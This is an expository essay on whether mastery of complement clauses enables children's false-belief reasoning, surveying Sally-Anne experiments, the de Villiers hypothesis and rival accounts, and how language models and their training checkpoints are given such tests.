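# Whether understanding other minds depends on complement syntax, and what this implies for language models

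## False-belief tests, complement clauses and language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to oneself. Psychologists usually test for it by asking whether a child expects someone to act on a belief that the child knows is false, and children begin to pass such tests at around the age of four. At about the same age they master sentences like "She thinks that it is a bird", in which one clause sits inside another as the object of a verb. The psychologists Jill and Peter de Villiers have argued that this grammar makes the reasoning possible. Others credit language in general, conversation, or an ability that infants have before they can speak. The dispute now also bears on language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, much of it about what people think. If grammar makes reasoning about false beliefs possible, a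 language model might learn to do it from text alone. Representing another person's false belief is also one of the abilities a system needs in order to deceive someone.

### Maxi, Sally and the Smarties tube

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the story that most later tests copy. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells it roughly as follows. Maxi and his mother keep some chocolate in the blue cupboard. Maxi goes out to the playground. While he is away, his mother eats a piece and moves the rest to the green cupboard before leaving. The child then has to say where Maxi will search for his chocolate once he is back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there.

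Wimmer and Perner told two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine and counted a child as correct only if the child pointed to the right place in both. The abstract of their paper, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints, gives the results: none of the children between three and four succeeded, against 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Forgetting explains little of this. When children between four and six went wrong, they had lost track of the object's original place in only about a fifth of cases. The stories then continued, with the main character wanting either to mislead a rival or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had answered the search question correctly went on to work out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. (His lie, in other words, sends the rival straight to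 the object.)

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for use with autistic children, and their version became the standard one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally returns. In the form that *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing* describes, the child then answers where Sally will look for the marble, where it really is, and where it was at the beginning. Only the first question tests for false belief. The other two are controls, since a child who gets either wrong has not followed the story, and their answer about Sally cannot show whether they understand false belief.

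In the unexpected-contents task, which uses no story, an experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets, and asks what is inside. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter then opens the tube, which holds pencils, and asks what another person, who has not looked inside, would think it contains. In a variant, the experimenter asks what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils" to both questions.

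Researchers test children on false beliefs because an observer can often predict what someone with a true belief will do without considering the belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces this reasoning to comments by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others on an earlier debate about chimpanzees. Suppose the chocolate is in the basket, and an observer expects a hungry person to look there. The observer may be attributing a belief to that person, or may be thinking only about where the chocolate is, since people tend to look for things where they are. The two ways of thinking lead to different predictions only when the person is mistaken about where the chocolate is.

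### The age at which children pass

Wimmer and Perner's percentages come from one experiment with a strict criterion. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies to get a steadier estimate. Children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time at 30 months, the youngest age in the data, and half the time at 44 months. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, which puts a child of 56 months at about 75% correct.

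Almost all of these studies offered two answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of up to about 41 months did significantly worse than that, and children of 48 months or more did significantly better. The younger children therefore make a particular error rather than guessing, saying that Maxi will go to where the chocolate is.

Wellman and colleagues also found that children did better when the move was presented as a trick on Maxi, when they took part in it, when the chocolate was removed from the scene, or when Maxi's state of mind was made more prominent. Each change roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer at every age, so the pattern of improvement with age stayed the same. Country also affected performance similarly across ages. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), children go from consistently wrong to consistently right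 answers everywhere researchers have looked, though somewhat earlier in some places than in others.

The meta-analysis found no reliable difference in children's performance between the question "Where does Maxi think his chocolate is?", which has one clause inside another, and "Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?", which does not. If three-year-olds failed only because they could not parse the first question, they would have done better on the second. Any connection between grammar and false-belief reasoning must therefore involve more than the ability to understand what the experimenter is asking.

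Some researchers dispute the usual figure of four years. When there are only two places to choose from, a child might pass without working out what Maxi believes. The child could reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know where the chocolate is and will look in the one wrong place. The monograph *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* calls this shortcut perceptual access reasoning. It no longer gives a single answer when a third cupboard is added, because there are then two wrong places. On tasks with three places, children do not succeed reliably until six or seven, according to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021). If this is right, many four-year-olds who pass the standard task understand that Maxi is ignorant without understanding what he believes. Most researchers still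 think children come to understand false beliefs in the preschool years, but the two-place studies alone cannot rule out the shortcut.

### Complement clauses

A complement clause is a clause that serves as the object of a verb, and complement syntax is the grammar of such clauses. In "She thinks that it is a bird", the object is the clause "it is a bird", whereas the object in "She sees the tree" is a noun phrase. The "that" before the clause is optional in English.

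Suppose a girl sees a kite caught in a tree and thinks it is a bird. "It is a bird" is false, but "She thinks that it is a bird" is true. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) are interested in such cases because a complement clause lets a speaker put a false proposition inside a true sentence. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution* applies the point to the experiments with the sentence "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket." Looking in the basket does not show whether this sentence is true, because its truth depends on what Sally thinks.

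Most other embedded clauses can't be false without making the whole sentence wrong. De Villiers and de Villiers contrast "Miriam said that she baked the bread" with "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread". If Miriam bought the bread in a shop, the sentence with "said" may still be accurate, but the one with "after" is wrong. Relative clauses, which describe a noun, behave like the "after" clause. "The girl is watching the bird that landed in the tree" is wrong if there is only a kite in the tree, whatever the girl believes.

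"Want to" differs in another way. In "She wants it to be a bird", the words "it to be a bird" have no tense and make no claim that could be true or false, so the fact that it is a kite does not contradict them. Young children seem to be sensitive to this difference. De Villiers and de Villiers report that three-year-olds who hear that Anna told a boy to play in the garden, but that he went to sleep instead, can correctly say what Anna told him to do. When they hear that Anna *said he was playing* in the garden, but that he went to sleep instead, and are asked what Anna said he was doing, they answer "sleeping". The story gives them the words they need, but they have trouble with a clause that makes a false claim about the world.

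The verb matters as much as the form of the clause. "She knows that it is a bird" has the same grammar as "She thinks that it is a bird", but the speaker takes it for granted that it is a bird. The linguists Kiparsky and Kiparsky, in *Fact* (1970), called predicates that carry this kind of presupposition "factive" and those that do not "non-factive". Their test is to negate the sentence and see whether the presupposition remains. "She doesn't know that it is a bird" still conveys that it is one, while "She doesn't think that it is a bird" leaves the matter open. "Say" is non-factive like "think", so both verbs can report an error.

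Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, ran six experiments on twenty English predicates and found little support for a sharp division between factive and non-factive ones. Even "know" sometimes takes a false complement, as when people say that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until two doctors showed that bacteria did. Still, "know" usually implies that its complement is true and "think" usually doesn't, which is all the argument about false belief needs. That argument depends on tensed complements under verbs like "think" and "say", which de Villiers and de Villiers regard as a tool for representing what another person wrongly believes.

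### How a language model learns, and how to give it the test

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, a program feeds the network text from a huge corpus and repeatedly adjusts its many parameters, the numbers used to compute these probabilities, so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. Nobody explicitly teaches it grammar or psychology. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

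Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses. They may then train it on pairs of responses so that it favours the one people prefer, and reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Some post-training aims to produce models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. All of these methods change how the model responds, and may therefore change its score on a test.

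Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared. This resembles a longitudinal study of a child, except that the researcher can go back and test the same learner at an earlier stage as often as necessary. Few developers publish both their checkpoints and their training data. The Allen Institute for AI has published both for its OLMo 2 model family, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues sampled 50 checkpoints from the pretraining of each model size.

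A base model cannot reliably answer questions, so researchers turn the false-belief task into a sentence to complete. The model receives the story of Sally and Anne, followed by "Sally thinks the marble is in the". The researcher then compares two probabilities:

P(basket | story) and P(box | story)

The word with the higher probability counts as the model's answer. If, for example, "basket" gets 0.30 and "box" gets 0.12, the model passes, even though more than half of the probability went to other words. The probability of a word made of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues add a correction so that the probability of "box" does not include that of longer words beginning with the same letters.

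The method suits base models and early checkpoints because it requires no skill at conversation. But it has the same weakness as the two-cupboard task, since it only measures which of two places the model is more likely to name. It also leaves out any reasoning that a post-trained model might have written before answering.

### What a pass shows

Bloom and German gave two reasons for not equating the false-belief task with theory of mind. One is that passing the task takes much more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, remember both of its locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look rather than where she should. The child must also set aside the sensible working assumption that people's beliefs are true.

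Three-year-olds also fail tasks that resemble the false-belief task but involve no beliefs. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In the screens task, a marble lies in a box behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket, and the child has to say where the hidden marble is. Because three-year-olds fail both tasks, their failure on the false-belief task doesn't show that their difficulty is with beliefs. Older autistic children pass both but fail the false-belief task, which suggests that their difficulty does concern beliefs.

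The meta-analysis partly answers this objection. If incidental task demands fully explained children's failures, some simplified version of the task should have brought the youngest children above chance. Wellman and colleagues concluded that none did, and took this as evidence of a real change in how children understand the mind. But pooling false-belief tasks cannot remove a difficulty that they all share, and Bloom and German hold that reasoning about a false belief is hard even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false.

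Their other reason is that theory of mind includes much more than passing this test. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Infants attribute goals to others, and some researchers argue that they even track false beliefs in nonverbal tests. Three-year-olds and older autistic children score equally low on the false-belief task but differ greatly in how they talk, pretend and deal with people, so the task must miss part of theory of mind.

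Despite their title, Bloom and German did not want to get rid of the task. They thought that failing it showed little, but that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. A pass by a language model is less secure evidence because the model, unlike a chimpanzee, may have encountered the story of Sally and Anne, and scholarly discussion of it, many times. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish a model that gives the same answers as people from one that arrives at them by the same kind of computation. They imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would recognise nothing, but it would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own head.

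Careful test design can rule out some of the shortcuts a model might use to pass. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 12 stories, each in 16 versions, and searched the training data of OLMo 2 to confirm that the stories were not in it. That rules out recall of those texts, though not familiarity with the genre. The versions vary which place the story mentions first and which last, and whether the final sentence says that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "goes" to get it. They also vary whether the character sees the object being moved, so a model that always favoured the object's original place would pass every false-belief story but fail every story in which the character saw the move.

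## The claim that complement syntax makes false-belief reasoning possible

The complement-syntax hypothesis, which psychologists also call linguistic determinism, is the claim that children can reason about false beliefs only once they have mastered complement clauses. This reverses the order one might expect, in which children first grasp that people can be wrong and then learn how to talk about it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought every concept had to come before its word, because nobody can learn a word for something they cannot think about.

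De Villiers (2000), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, answers Fodor by arguing that a word can draw attention to what a group of things has in common, which people may miss even when they can tell the things apart. Anyone can tell a cassette in its case from a mop in a bucket, or a jigsaw piece in its puzzle from a frog in a tank. Few people notice unprompted that the cassette and the jigsaw piece fit tightly, while the mop and the frog fit loosely. Korean distinguishes tight fit from loose fit, so a child learning Korean has a reason to notice.

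A word usually prompts people to notice the difference between tight and loose fit, but rewarding someone for always picking the tight-fitting item might work as well. De Villiers makes a stronger claim about false beliefs. She thinks a child could not come to conceive of them without language.

### A false proposition inside a true sentence

To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, a child who knows it isn't in the blue cupboard has to reason from the proposition that it is, without asserting that proposition. De Villiers' first premise is that few kinds of representation allow this. A picture can show the chocolate in the blue cupboard, but nothing in the picture marks this as Maxi's mistake. (She borrows an example from Fodor, the difficulty of drawing a man *not* scratching his nose.) A single word is not enough either. De Villiers and de Villiers point out that "deluded" conveys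 that someone is wrong but not what he wrongly believes, so it doesn't indicate what he will do.

The next premise is that a complement clause under a non-factive verb can represent a false belief. "She thinks that it is a bird" can be true when the thing in the tree is a kite, and its subject identifies the person who is wrong. Disjunction and negation also allow a true sentence to contain a false clause, as in "the chocolate is in the blue cupboard or the green one" or a sentence beginning "it is not the case that", but they don't attribute the false clause to anybody.

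People do use complement clauses to report false beliefs. Brandt, Hargreaves and Theakston told stories to English- and German-speaking children of four and five, and to adults. The stories included sentences such as "He thinks that she's not feeling well", and the experimenters then asked why he did not play with her. Listeners mostly repeated the whole sentence, including "He thinks", when the belief turned out to be false, but often said only that she wasn't feeling well when it turned out to be true. Complement clauses are evidently useful for this, but people may still be able to think about false beliefs without them.

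Fodor would reject this inference because he held that adults, infants and animals all think in an inner code with the expressive power of a spoken language. If he was right, a child could represent Maxi's belief in that code before learning any English. De Villiers does not rule out such a code, but she replies that something must still lead the child to group together events as varied and hard to observe as false beliefs, and that only the verbs and clauses of a natural language do so. Analyzing sentences cannot settle this claim, because it is about what children learn from.

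### From saying to thinking

According to de Villiers, children learn from "say" that the clause after "think" may be false, so they don't need to understand beliefs first. When a parent complains "You said you ate your peas!" and the peas are still on the plate, the child can remember the words and see the peas, but nobody can check a thought in this way.

De Villiers proposes that children come to reason about false beliefs in five steps. They begin by matching simple sentences to events, hearing "the dog is on the chair" when the dog is on the chair. Then they meet sentences that do not match events, in pretend play and in people's mistakes. Next they learn to put one clause inside another, as in "Mother says the dog is on the chair", but they still take the inner clause as a claim about the world. In the fourth step, the crucial one, they hear reports of lies and mistakes and realise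 that "Mother says a cat is on the chair" can be true when there is only a dog on it. Finally they extend the pattern to "think" and "believe". De Villiers regards the fourth step as a change in the child's grammar. Many linguists hold that the grammar of verbs like "know" includes a formal feature that requires their complements to be true, and she suggests that children must set an equivalent feature to show that the clause after "say" or "think" can be false.

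The evidence for this order is thin. It comes from Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman's study of children's everyday speech, in which three of the four children they followed most closely went from verbs of communication to mental verbs. The study also poses a difficulty for de Villiers's account, because it found that children start to mention mistaken beliefs at around three, several months before they pass the standard tests. One boy, Abe, had painted his hands shortly before he turned three. Asked why, he said, "I thought my hands are paper." De Villiers replies that producing such a sentence occasionally, under the right conditions, doesn't show the reliable command that a test demands. But children could also have the concept before they can use it reliably, and Bartsch and Wellman took these remarks as signs that they do.

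### An item from the memory-for-complements test

De Villiers and Jennie Pyers measured reliable command of complements with a task now called the memory-for-complements test. De Villiers (2021) gives an example in *With Language in Mind*. The child hears that a woman said a girl had a bug in her hair, when it was really a leaf. The experimenter asks, "What did the woman say the girl had in her hair?" The right answer is a bug. On items like this, three-year-olds name the real object instead, the same mistake they make with the boy in the garden.

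The question's grammar explains how they might go wrong. "What" is the object of "had", and the clause containing "had" is the object of "say", so the child has to interpret the two verbs together. A child who treats the inner clause as a separate claim about the world will instead answer what the girl really had in her hair. Only some subordinate clauses can contain the thing being asked about. "Where did the girl think the train was going?" can be about the train's destination, but "Where did the girl sit when the train came?" can only be about where she sat.

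The original test had twelve items, half with verbs of thinking and half with "say" or "tell". A child needed ten correct answers to pass. In de Villiers and Pyers' longitudinal study, children passed this test before they passed false-belief tasks.

Like a false-belief task, the bug question requires the child to hold back an answer that matches reality and give one that does not, so the two share more than grammar. *About the Relation Between Implicit Theory of Mind & the Comprehension of Complement Sentences* (Poltrock, 2010) used eye tracking to test how much this conflict matters. German three-year-olds heard what a character believed, and their eye movements were used to measure where they expected the character to go. When the belief was false, they showed no sign of having understood the sentence. When the story left open whether the belief was true, children from three years and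 nine months looked to the right place. So the older three-year-olds could follow a complement clause as long as it did not conflict with something they knew.

De Villiers and de Villiers cite two studies that disagree on whether language scores still correlate with false-belief scores when the test doesn't set what someone said against a known truth. In a Dutch study, children reported what different people had said about an event when nobody knew the truth, and their scores were unrelated to their false-belief scores. In an English study, children had to recall what someone had said after hearing an irrelevant sentence, and the scores did correlate. If the Dutch result is the better guide, false-belief success is associated with accepting that an embedded clause can be false, rather than with the ability to embed one. De Villiers' fourth step allows for that, but it makes the language test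 uncomfortably similar to the ability it should explain. Questions about what someone said keep the two somewhat separate, because a liar says something false without believing it.

### Needed to learn, or needed every time

The hypothesis has two readings. On the developmental reading, children need complement clauses to acquire the ability to reason about false beliefs, but may later do this reasoning in some other mental format. On the online reading, even adults use such clauses each time they reason about a belief. In 2000 de Villiers committed herself only to the developmental reading, writing that natural language need not end up as the medium of these thoughts.

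According to *Theory of mind in SLI revisited*, a study of children with language disorder, the developmental reading predicts that for children whose grammar develops late, mastery of complements will determine success even on low-verbal tasks, which require a deliberate answer but little language. If these children failed only the tasks that need a lot of language, the simplest explanation would be that they had not understood the story or the question.

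The online reading also predicts that people who can already reason about false beliefs will lose that ability if brain damage destroys their grammar, and will struggle to use it while another task occupies their language. Adults with severe aphasia who pass false-belief tasks are therefore evidence against the online reading, but not against the developmental one. An infant who understood false beliefs before having any grammar would be a counterexample to both.

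In an experiment by Newton and de Villiers, adults who repeated speech aloud while watching a video about a false belief could not predict the ending, but adults who tapped out a rhythm could. Later researchers found that a sufficiently difficult rhythm interferes just as much, so repeating speech may disrupt attention or memory rather than grammar. De Villiers now suggests that people may need language to develop false-belief reasoning but not to use it afterwards. But she is also drawn to the linguist Wolfram Hinzen's more radical idea that grammar gives human thought its structure. That idea would fit better with the view that adults need language whenever they reason about false beliefs.

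### German "want"

Perner, Sprung and colleagues (2003), in *Want That is Understood Well before Say That, Think That*, tested the hypothesis in German, where "want" takes the same kind of clause as "think":

*Mutter will, dass Andreas ins Bett geht.* (Mother wants Andreas to go to bed.)

*Mutter glaubt, dass Andreas ins Bett geht.* (Mother thinks that Andreas is going to bed.)

Translated word for word, the first sentence is "Mother wants that Andreas into bed goes". If children's difficulty lay in the form of the clause, they should find both sentences equally hard. The 79 children in the study were between two and a half and four and a half years old. In one story, John is still playing when his mother talks about him going to bed. When she said that he should be going to bed, more than 70% of the children correctly answered that she wanted him to, but when she said that he *was* going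 to bed, about 70% wrongly answered that she thought or said he was still playing. Correct answers about thinking and saying emerged together with success on the false-belief task.

De Villiers responded by restricting the claim to realis complement clauses, meaning those with an independent truth value. The German clause after "want" doesn't have one, and neither does the English infinitive. To show that children respond to the clause and not just to the verb, she kept the verb the same and changed the clause. Children did better with "Does Mom think that Bella should wash the dog?" than with "Does Mom think Bella washed the dog?" They also found "What did Dad say to buy?" easier than "What did Dad say he bought?", and data from 674 children confirmed that difference. Spanish often has a subjunctive where English has an infinitive. In a sample of 357 Spanish–English bilingual children, the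 clause with an independent truth value was harder in each language.

Children's trouble, then, is not simply with the verb "think". The German case needs further explanation, because the clauses after "think" and "want" have the same form. De Villiers points out that after "think", but not after "want", German speakers can leave out *dass* and put the verb where it would stand in a main clause, as in *Maria denkt, Peter kommt heute* ("Maria thinks Peter is coming today"). Adults often use this form when they talk to children, who could learn from it that the clause after "think" makes a claim.

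This is a plausible account of how German children might learn the difference, but it has two weaknesses. *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks* notes that de Villiers first identified the key feature as the *that*-clause itself and later as the distinction between realis and irrealis. That distinction is partly a matter of meaning, and a German child cannot identify it from a single sentence. It also fits Perner's rival explanation, that children pass false-belief tasks when they come to appreciate differences in perspective. If the real difficulty is with conflicting points of view, a clause about what John should do ought to be easy, because it conflicts with nothing the child can see. The two explanations therefore agree fairly well about which clauses are hard.

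If only clauses with their own truth value matter, they should predict false-belief success better than infinitives do. *Relationship between different types of complement syntax and false belief* compared "that" clauses with "to" clauses in English- and Cantonese-speaking children. Both correlated with false-belief scores, but neither predicted them independently, contrary to what the restricted hypothesis predicts. Later studies of the same comparison have given mixed results.

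The linguists Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz argue instead that children's difficulty comes from how people use "think" in conversation. People often say "I think it's raining" just to tell someone that it's raining, so a child may take the inner clause as the speaker's main point. With Shevaun Lewis, they argue that when an experiment controls for this, three-year-olds understand "think" much as adults do, even when the belief is false. De Villiers and two colleagues tried longer questions, such as "When did Mom think that Dad said the boy got his train?" Children between three and a half and five and a half gave the "reality" answer (when he actually got it) less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for questions with one clause fewer. De Villiers takes this as a sign that the extra clause forces the right grammatical analysis. But the result could also fit Hacquard and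 Lidz's account, since "Mom thinks that Dad said" is much harder to hear as a passing remark.

### "Falsely think" in Cantonese and Mandarin

Chinese languages are a useful test because they give a child fewer grammatical clues. Mandarin and Cantonese do not mark tense on verbs, so, unlike in English, a clause about what someone wants looks the same as one about what someone thinks. But both languages have a verb that means "falsely think" (*yiwei* in Mandarin and *jiwai* in Cantonese). English speakers usually have to work out from the context whether a reported thought was mistaken.

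In Cantonese, verb meaning seems to matter more for false-belief understanding than sentence structure does. De Villiers and de Villiers describe a large longitudinal study in Hong Kong in which children did surprisingly badly on the memory-for-complements test even at age six. Their scores correlated with false-belief understanding, but mastery of complements did not seem to be a prerequisite for it. Him Cheung and colleagues found that children's grasp of sentences with "falsely think" was the best predictor of their false-belief scores, and that their grasp of complements under "say" added no predictive power.

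The results in Mandarin are more mixed. In one experiment, children who could tell *yiwei* from "know" did better on false-belief tasks. Another study found a robust correlation between performance on false-belief tasks and on complement clauses, among both autistic and typically developing children. Training on complements has also improved Mandarin speakers' false-belief reasoning, although some children improved without getting better at complements. A meta-analysis that de Villiers and de Villiers cite included 18 studies comparing complements with general language ability. Ten favoured general language, and six of those ten tested children learning Cantonese or Korean.

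De Villiers attributes the Chinese results to how lightly Chinese marks complement clauses. She may be right that a test built around English questions poorly measures a Cantonese-speaking child's knowledge of grammar. But Chinese-speaking children come to understand false beliefs, so tense and other visible marks of a complement clause cannot be what makes this understanding possible for children in general. Embedding might still make it possible, since *yiwei* also takes a clause as its object.

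The results for *yiwei* ("falsely think") are hard to interpret because a child who knows what the word means already understands that a belief can be false. Such children should do better on false-belief tasks whether the word led to the concept or the reverse, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

### Pretending

"She pretends that the banana is a telephone" can be true even though its tensed complement clause is false. *Let's pretend*, by Jay Garfield and colleagues, reports that children understand talk about pretence, including the grammar and meaning of its complement clauses, well before they pass standard false-belief tasks. De Villiers herself lists "pretend" alongside "think" as a mental verb whose complement can be false. Restricting the hypothesis to clauses with a truth value therefore does not obviously exclude "pretend".

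A defender can fairly reply, both here and in the German case, that complement clauses are necessary for false-belief reasoning but not sufficient. Only a child who understood false beliefs without complement clauses would refute the hypothesis outright. But the hypothesis was appealing partly because it explained why children begin to pass false-belief tests at around four, and it explains less of that delay the more of the grammar they already have at three.

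Perner's explanation is that three-year-olds can keep a pretend world apart from the real one but do not yet see that Maxi takes the false proposition to be true and will act on it. Someone who believes that a banana is a telephone expects an answer, while someone who is only pretending does not. De Villiers regards this account as compatible with hers, because a full complement clause could let a child move from "thinking of" something to "thinking that" it is so. But "pretends that" and "thinks that" have the same structure, so structure alone cannot teach a child the difference between them.

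Garfield and colleagues still give grammar a role. They think pretend play familiarizes children with representations that do not match reality and teaches them how verbs with complement clauses work, which prepares them to talk about beliefs and so to understand them. The de Villiers have moved in a similar direction. In 2025 they argued for their "complements facilitate reasoning" hypothesis, that these clauses help a child consider several perspectives and choose between them. They add that a child needs a certain amount of vocabulary and executive function, the control processes that hold back a ready response.

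## Rival accounts of how children come to understand beliefs

By the time children master complement clauses, they have usually also learned more words, taken part in more conversations and become better at holding back a wrong answer. Psychologists have proposed each of these changes as the real reason four-year-olds begin to pass false-belief tests. Others think four-year-olds have gained no new understanding of beliefs and can now show what they already understood as infants.

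### Language in general

In a 1999 study, Janet Astington and Jennifer Jenkins tested 59 three-year-olds three times over seven months. They gave the children false-belief tasks, tasks about the difference between how an object looks and what it really is, and a standard test of grammar and word meaning. Children with better language later did better on the theory-of-mind tasks, even after Astington and Jenkins controlled for the children's earlier scores on those tasks. Earlier theory of mind did not predict later language. If children first grasped beliefs and then learned to talk about them, one would expect earlier theory of mind to have at least some influence on later language.

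The language test covered much more grammar than complement clauses, so the result fits the view that children come to understand beliefs through language as a whole. On that view, language might still provide a format for thinking about situations that conflict with what a child can see, as de Villiers holds, but no single construction would be necessary. Astington and Jenkins attributed most of language's contribution to grammar. A later study, *How language relates to belief, desire, and emotion understanding*, reports contradictory results. In one of its experiments, word meaning contributed independently on all three occasions and grammar on none, but a second experiment did not lead to the same conclusion.

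Studies disagree about whether grammar or vocabulary matters more, perhaps because the two grow together. A bigger problem for the general-language account is that it leaves unclear how language helps children understand beliefs. Children with good language skills will also follow a test's story and question better, and could score higher for that reason alone.

### Conversations in which people disagree

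Harris, de Rosnay and Pons (2005), in *Language and children's understanding of mental states*, consider three things a child might gain from talk: words for mental states, grammar for embedding one thought in another, and exposure to different perspectives on the same topic. They think exposure to different perspectives is the most promising explanation.

Suppose a girl says "The dog's in the garden" and her brother answers "No, he's upstairs." Neither sentence contains a complement clause. But the girl can tell that her brother thinks the dog is somewhere else, and if she then finds it in the garden, she can tell that he was wrong. On this account, language helps children understand beliefs by giving them information about what other people think and practice in comparing it with what they think themselves. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that children whose mothers talk a lot about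 mental states understand those states better. But such talk also contains many complement clauses, so this evidence alone cannot separate the effect of hearing about other perspectives from the effect of grammar.

Tomasello (2018), in *How children come to understand false beliefs*, treats conversation as a late stage in a longer development. As *The SocialAI school* summarises his theory, six-month-olds can follow someone's gaze, which involves only one perspective at a time. From about nine months, an infant and an adult can attend to the same thing, both aware that they are doing so. At two or three, children begin to share attention to what people say and encounter disagreements about where something is. To resolve these disagreements, they form an "objective" perspective, an idea of how things are regardless of who is looking, and relate each person's view to it.

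This would explain why infants and apes pass only some kinds of false-belief task. They can keep track of what another individual has seen, but a four-year-old can also compare Maxi's view with her own and with the facts. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, a critical review of Tomasello's theory, describes how the theory treats three-year-olds' failures as a dip between the successes of infants and four-year-olds, caused by the shift to an objective perspective. The review is sceptical about this dip, with some reason. Infants succeed on tasks that measure looking or helping, while three-year-olds fail tasks that require them to answer questions, so the apparent dip may come from comparing different tests.

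### Learning to read minds

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives conversation an even larger role. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she argues that people acquire theory of mind from their culture, much as they acquire literacy. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a genetic specialisation for reading. Yet reading relies on specialised brain areas, varies between cultures and can go wrong in a heritable way, as in dyslexia. Researchers have cited the same kinds of facts about theory of mind, including the heritability of autism, as evidence that it is inborn. But such facts can't show that if they also hold for a skill that children have to be taught.

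Heyes also cites a finding that five-year-old identical twins are no more alike in theory of mind than non-identical twins of the same age. This suggests that genes do little to explain why some children are ahead of others. The finding doesn't rule out an inherited starting point that all children share, because twin comparisons only concern differences between people.

Heyes argues that children get their concepts of the mind from parents and other experts. She therefore expects that someone who missed out on talk about minds could not make up for it by spending more years among people. If children could instead learn about beliefs by introspection, or by testing hypotheses about why people act as they do, the extra years should let that person catch up. On Heyes's view, language supplies the information from which a child builds theory of mind, and complement clauses are at most one form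 that information takes.

Many followers of the philosopher Paul Grice think that a listener has to work out what a speaker intends. If so, children would need theory of mind before anyone could teach it to them. Heyes replies that children can start communicating with only a basic grasp of what people want and have seen. That seems plausible for a toddler's conversations, but it is harder to explain on her account why infants who cannot yet talk seem to expect other people to act on false beliefs.

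### The green box and the yellow box

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman who hid a toy in a green box. While she was away, the toy moved to a yellow box. She came back and reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was. If she had seen the toy move, they looked longer when she reached into the green one. Researchers who use this method treat longer looking as a sign that the infant didn't expect the event.

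Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, conclude from this and similar experiments that children can attribute false beliefs by their second year. They think three-year-olds fail the standard task because it demands more than representing a belief. A child who is asked where Sally will look has to represent Sally's false belief, use it to select an answer, and resist answering from her own knowledge, all at once. An infant watching the woman with the boxes only has to represent the belief. Doing all three together may overwhelm a three-year-old, or the connections between the brain regions involved may still be too inefficient.

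The emphasis on inhibition is part of a broader view that executive function is the limiting factor. De Villiers and de Villiers describe it as one of the main alternatives to their own view. On this view, the child needs working memory to keep two locations in mind and inhibitory control to resist naming the real one, and both abilities improve considerably at around four or five. Language plays no essential role in this account, though it may help a child understand the question.

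Alan Leslie combined inhibition with an inborn mechanism for representing beliefs. The mechanism generates several beliefs that Sally might have, and a "selection processor" picks one by inhibiting the others. On this account, young children fail because the processor matures slowly. Apperly and Butterfill, in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, relay the objection that the processor could pick the right belief only if it could already reason about beliefs.

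Inhibition can't be the whole explanation. When Anne takes the marble away, the child has much less of a reality-based answer to suppress, but young children still perform at chance. Baillargeon and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of selecting a response. A theory is hard to refute if its proponents can always add another source of difficulty, but this one does make some predictions. Practice at selecting a response might help children pass this version, and toddlers who watch an adult take the Sally–Anne test should look longer when the adult wrongly points to the marble's current location.

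On a stronger executive-function account, children need executive function to acquire the concept of belief as well as to answer questions about it, because a child who cannot set her own view aside learns little about other people's. Like complement clauses, executive function might be needed only while theory of mind develops. *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development* warns that studies of young children alone can't easily show whether this is so.

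### What language adds to an inborn ability

Children's language and social lives affect when they pass false-belief tests, which is puzzling if infants already understand false beliefs. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, accepts that theory of mind is inborn but thinks executive demands cannot explain these effects. Westra proposes that children learn from conversation how people talk about beliefs, and that this changes how they interpret the task. Before learning this, a three-year-old might think the experimenter is asking where Sally should look.

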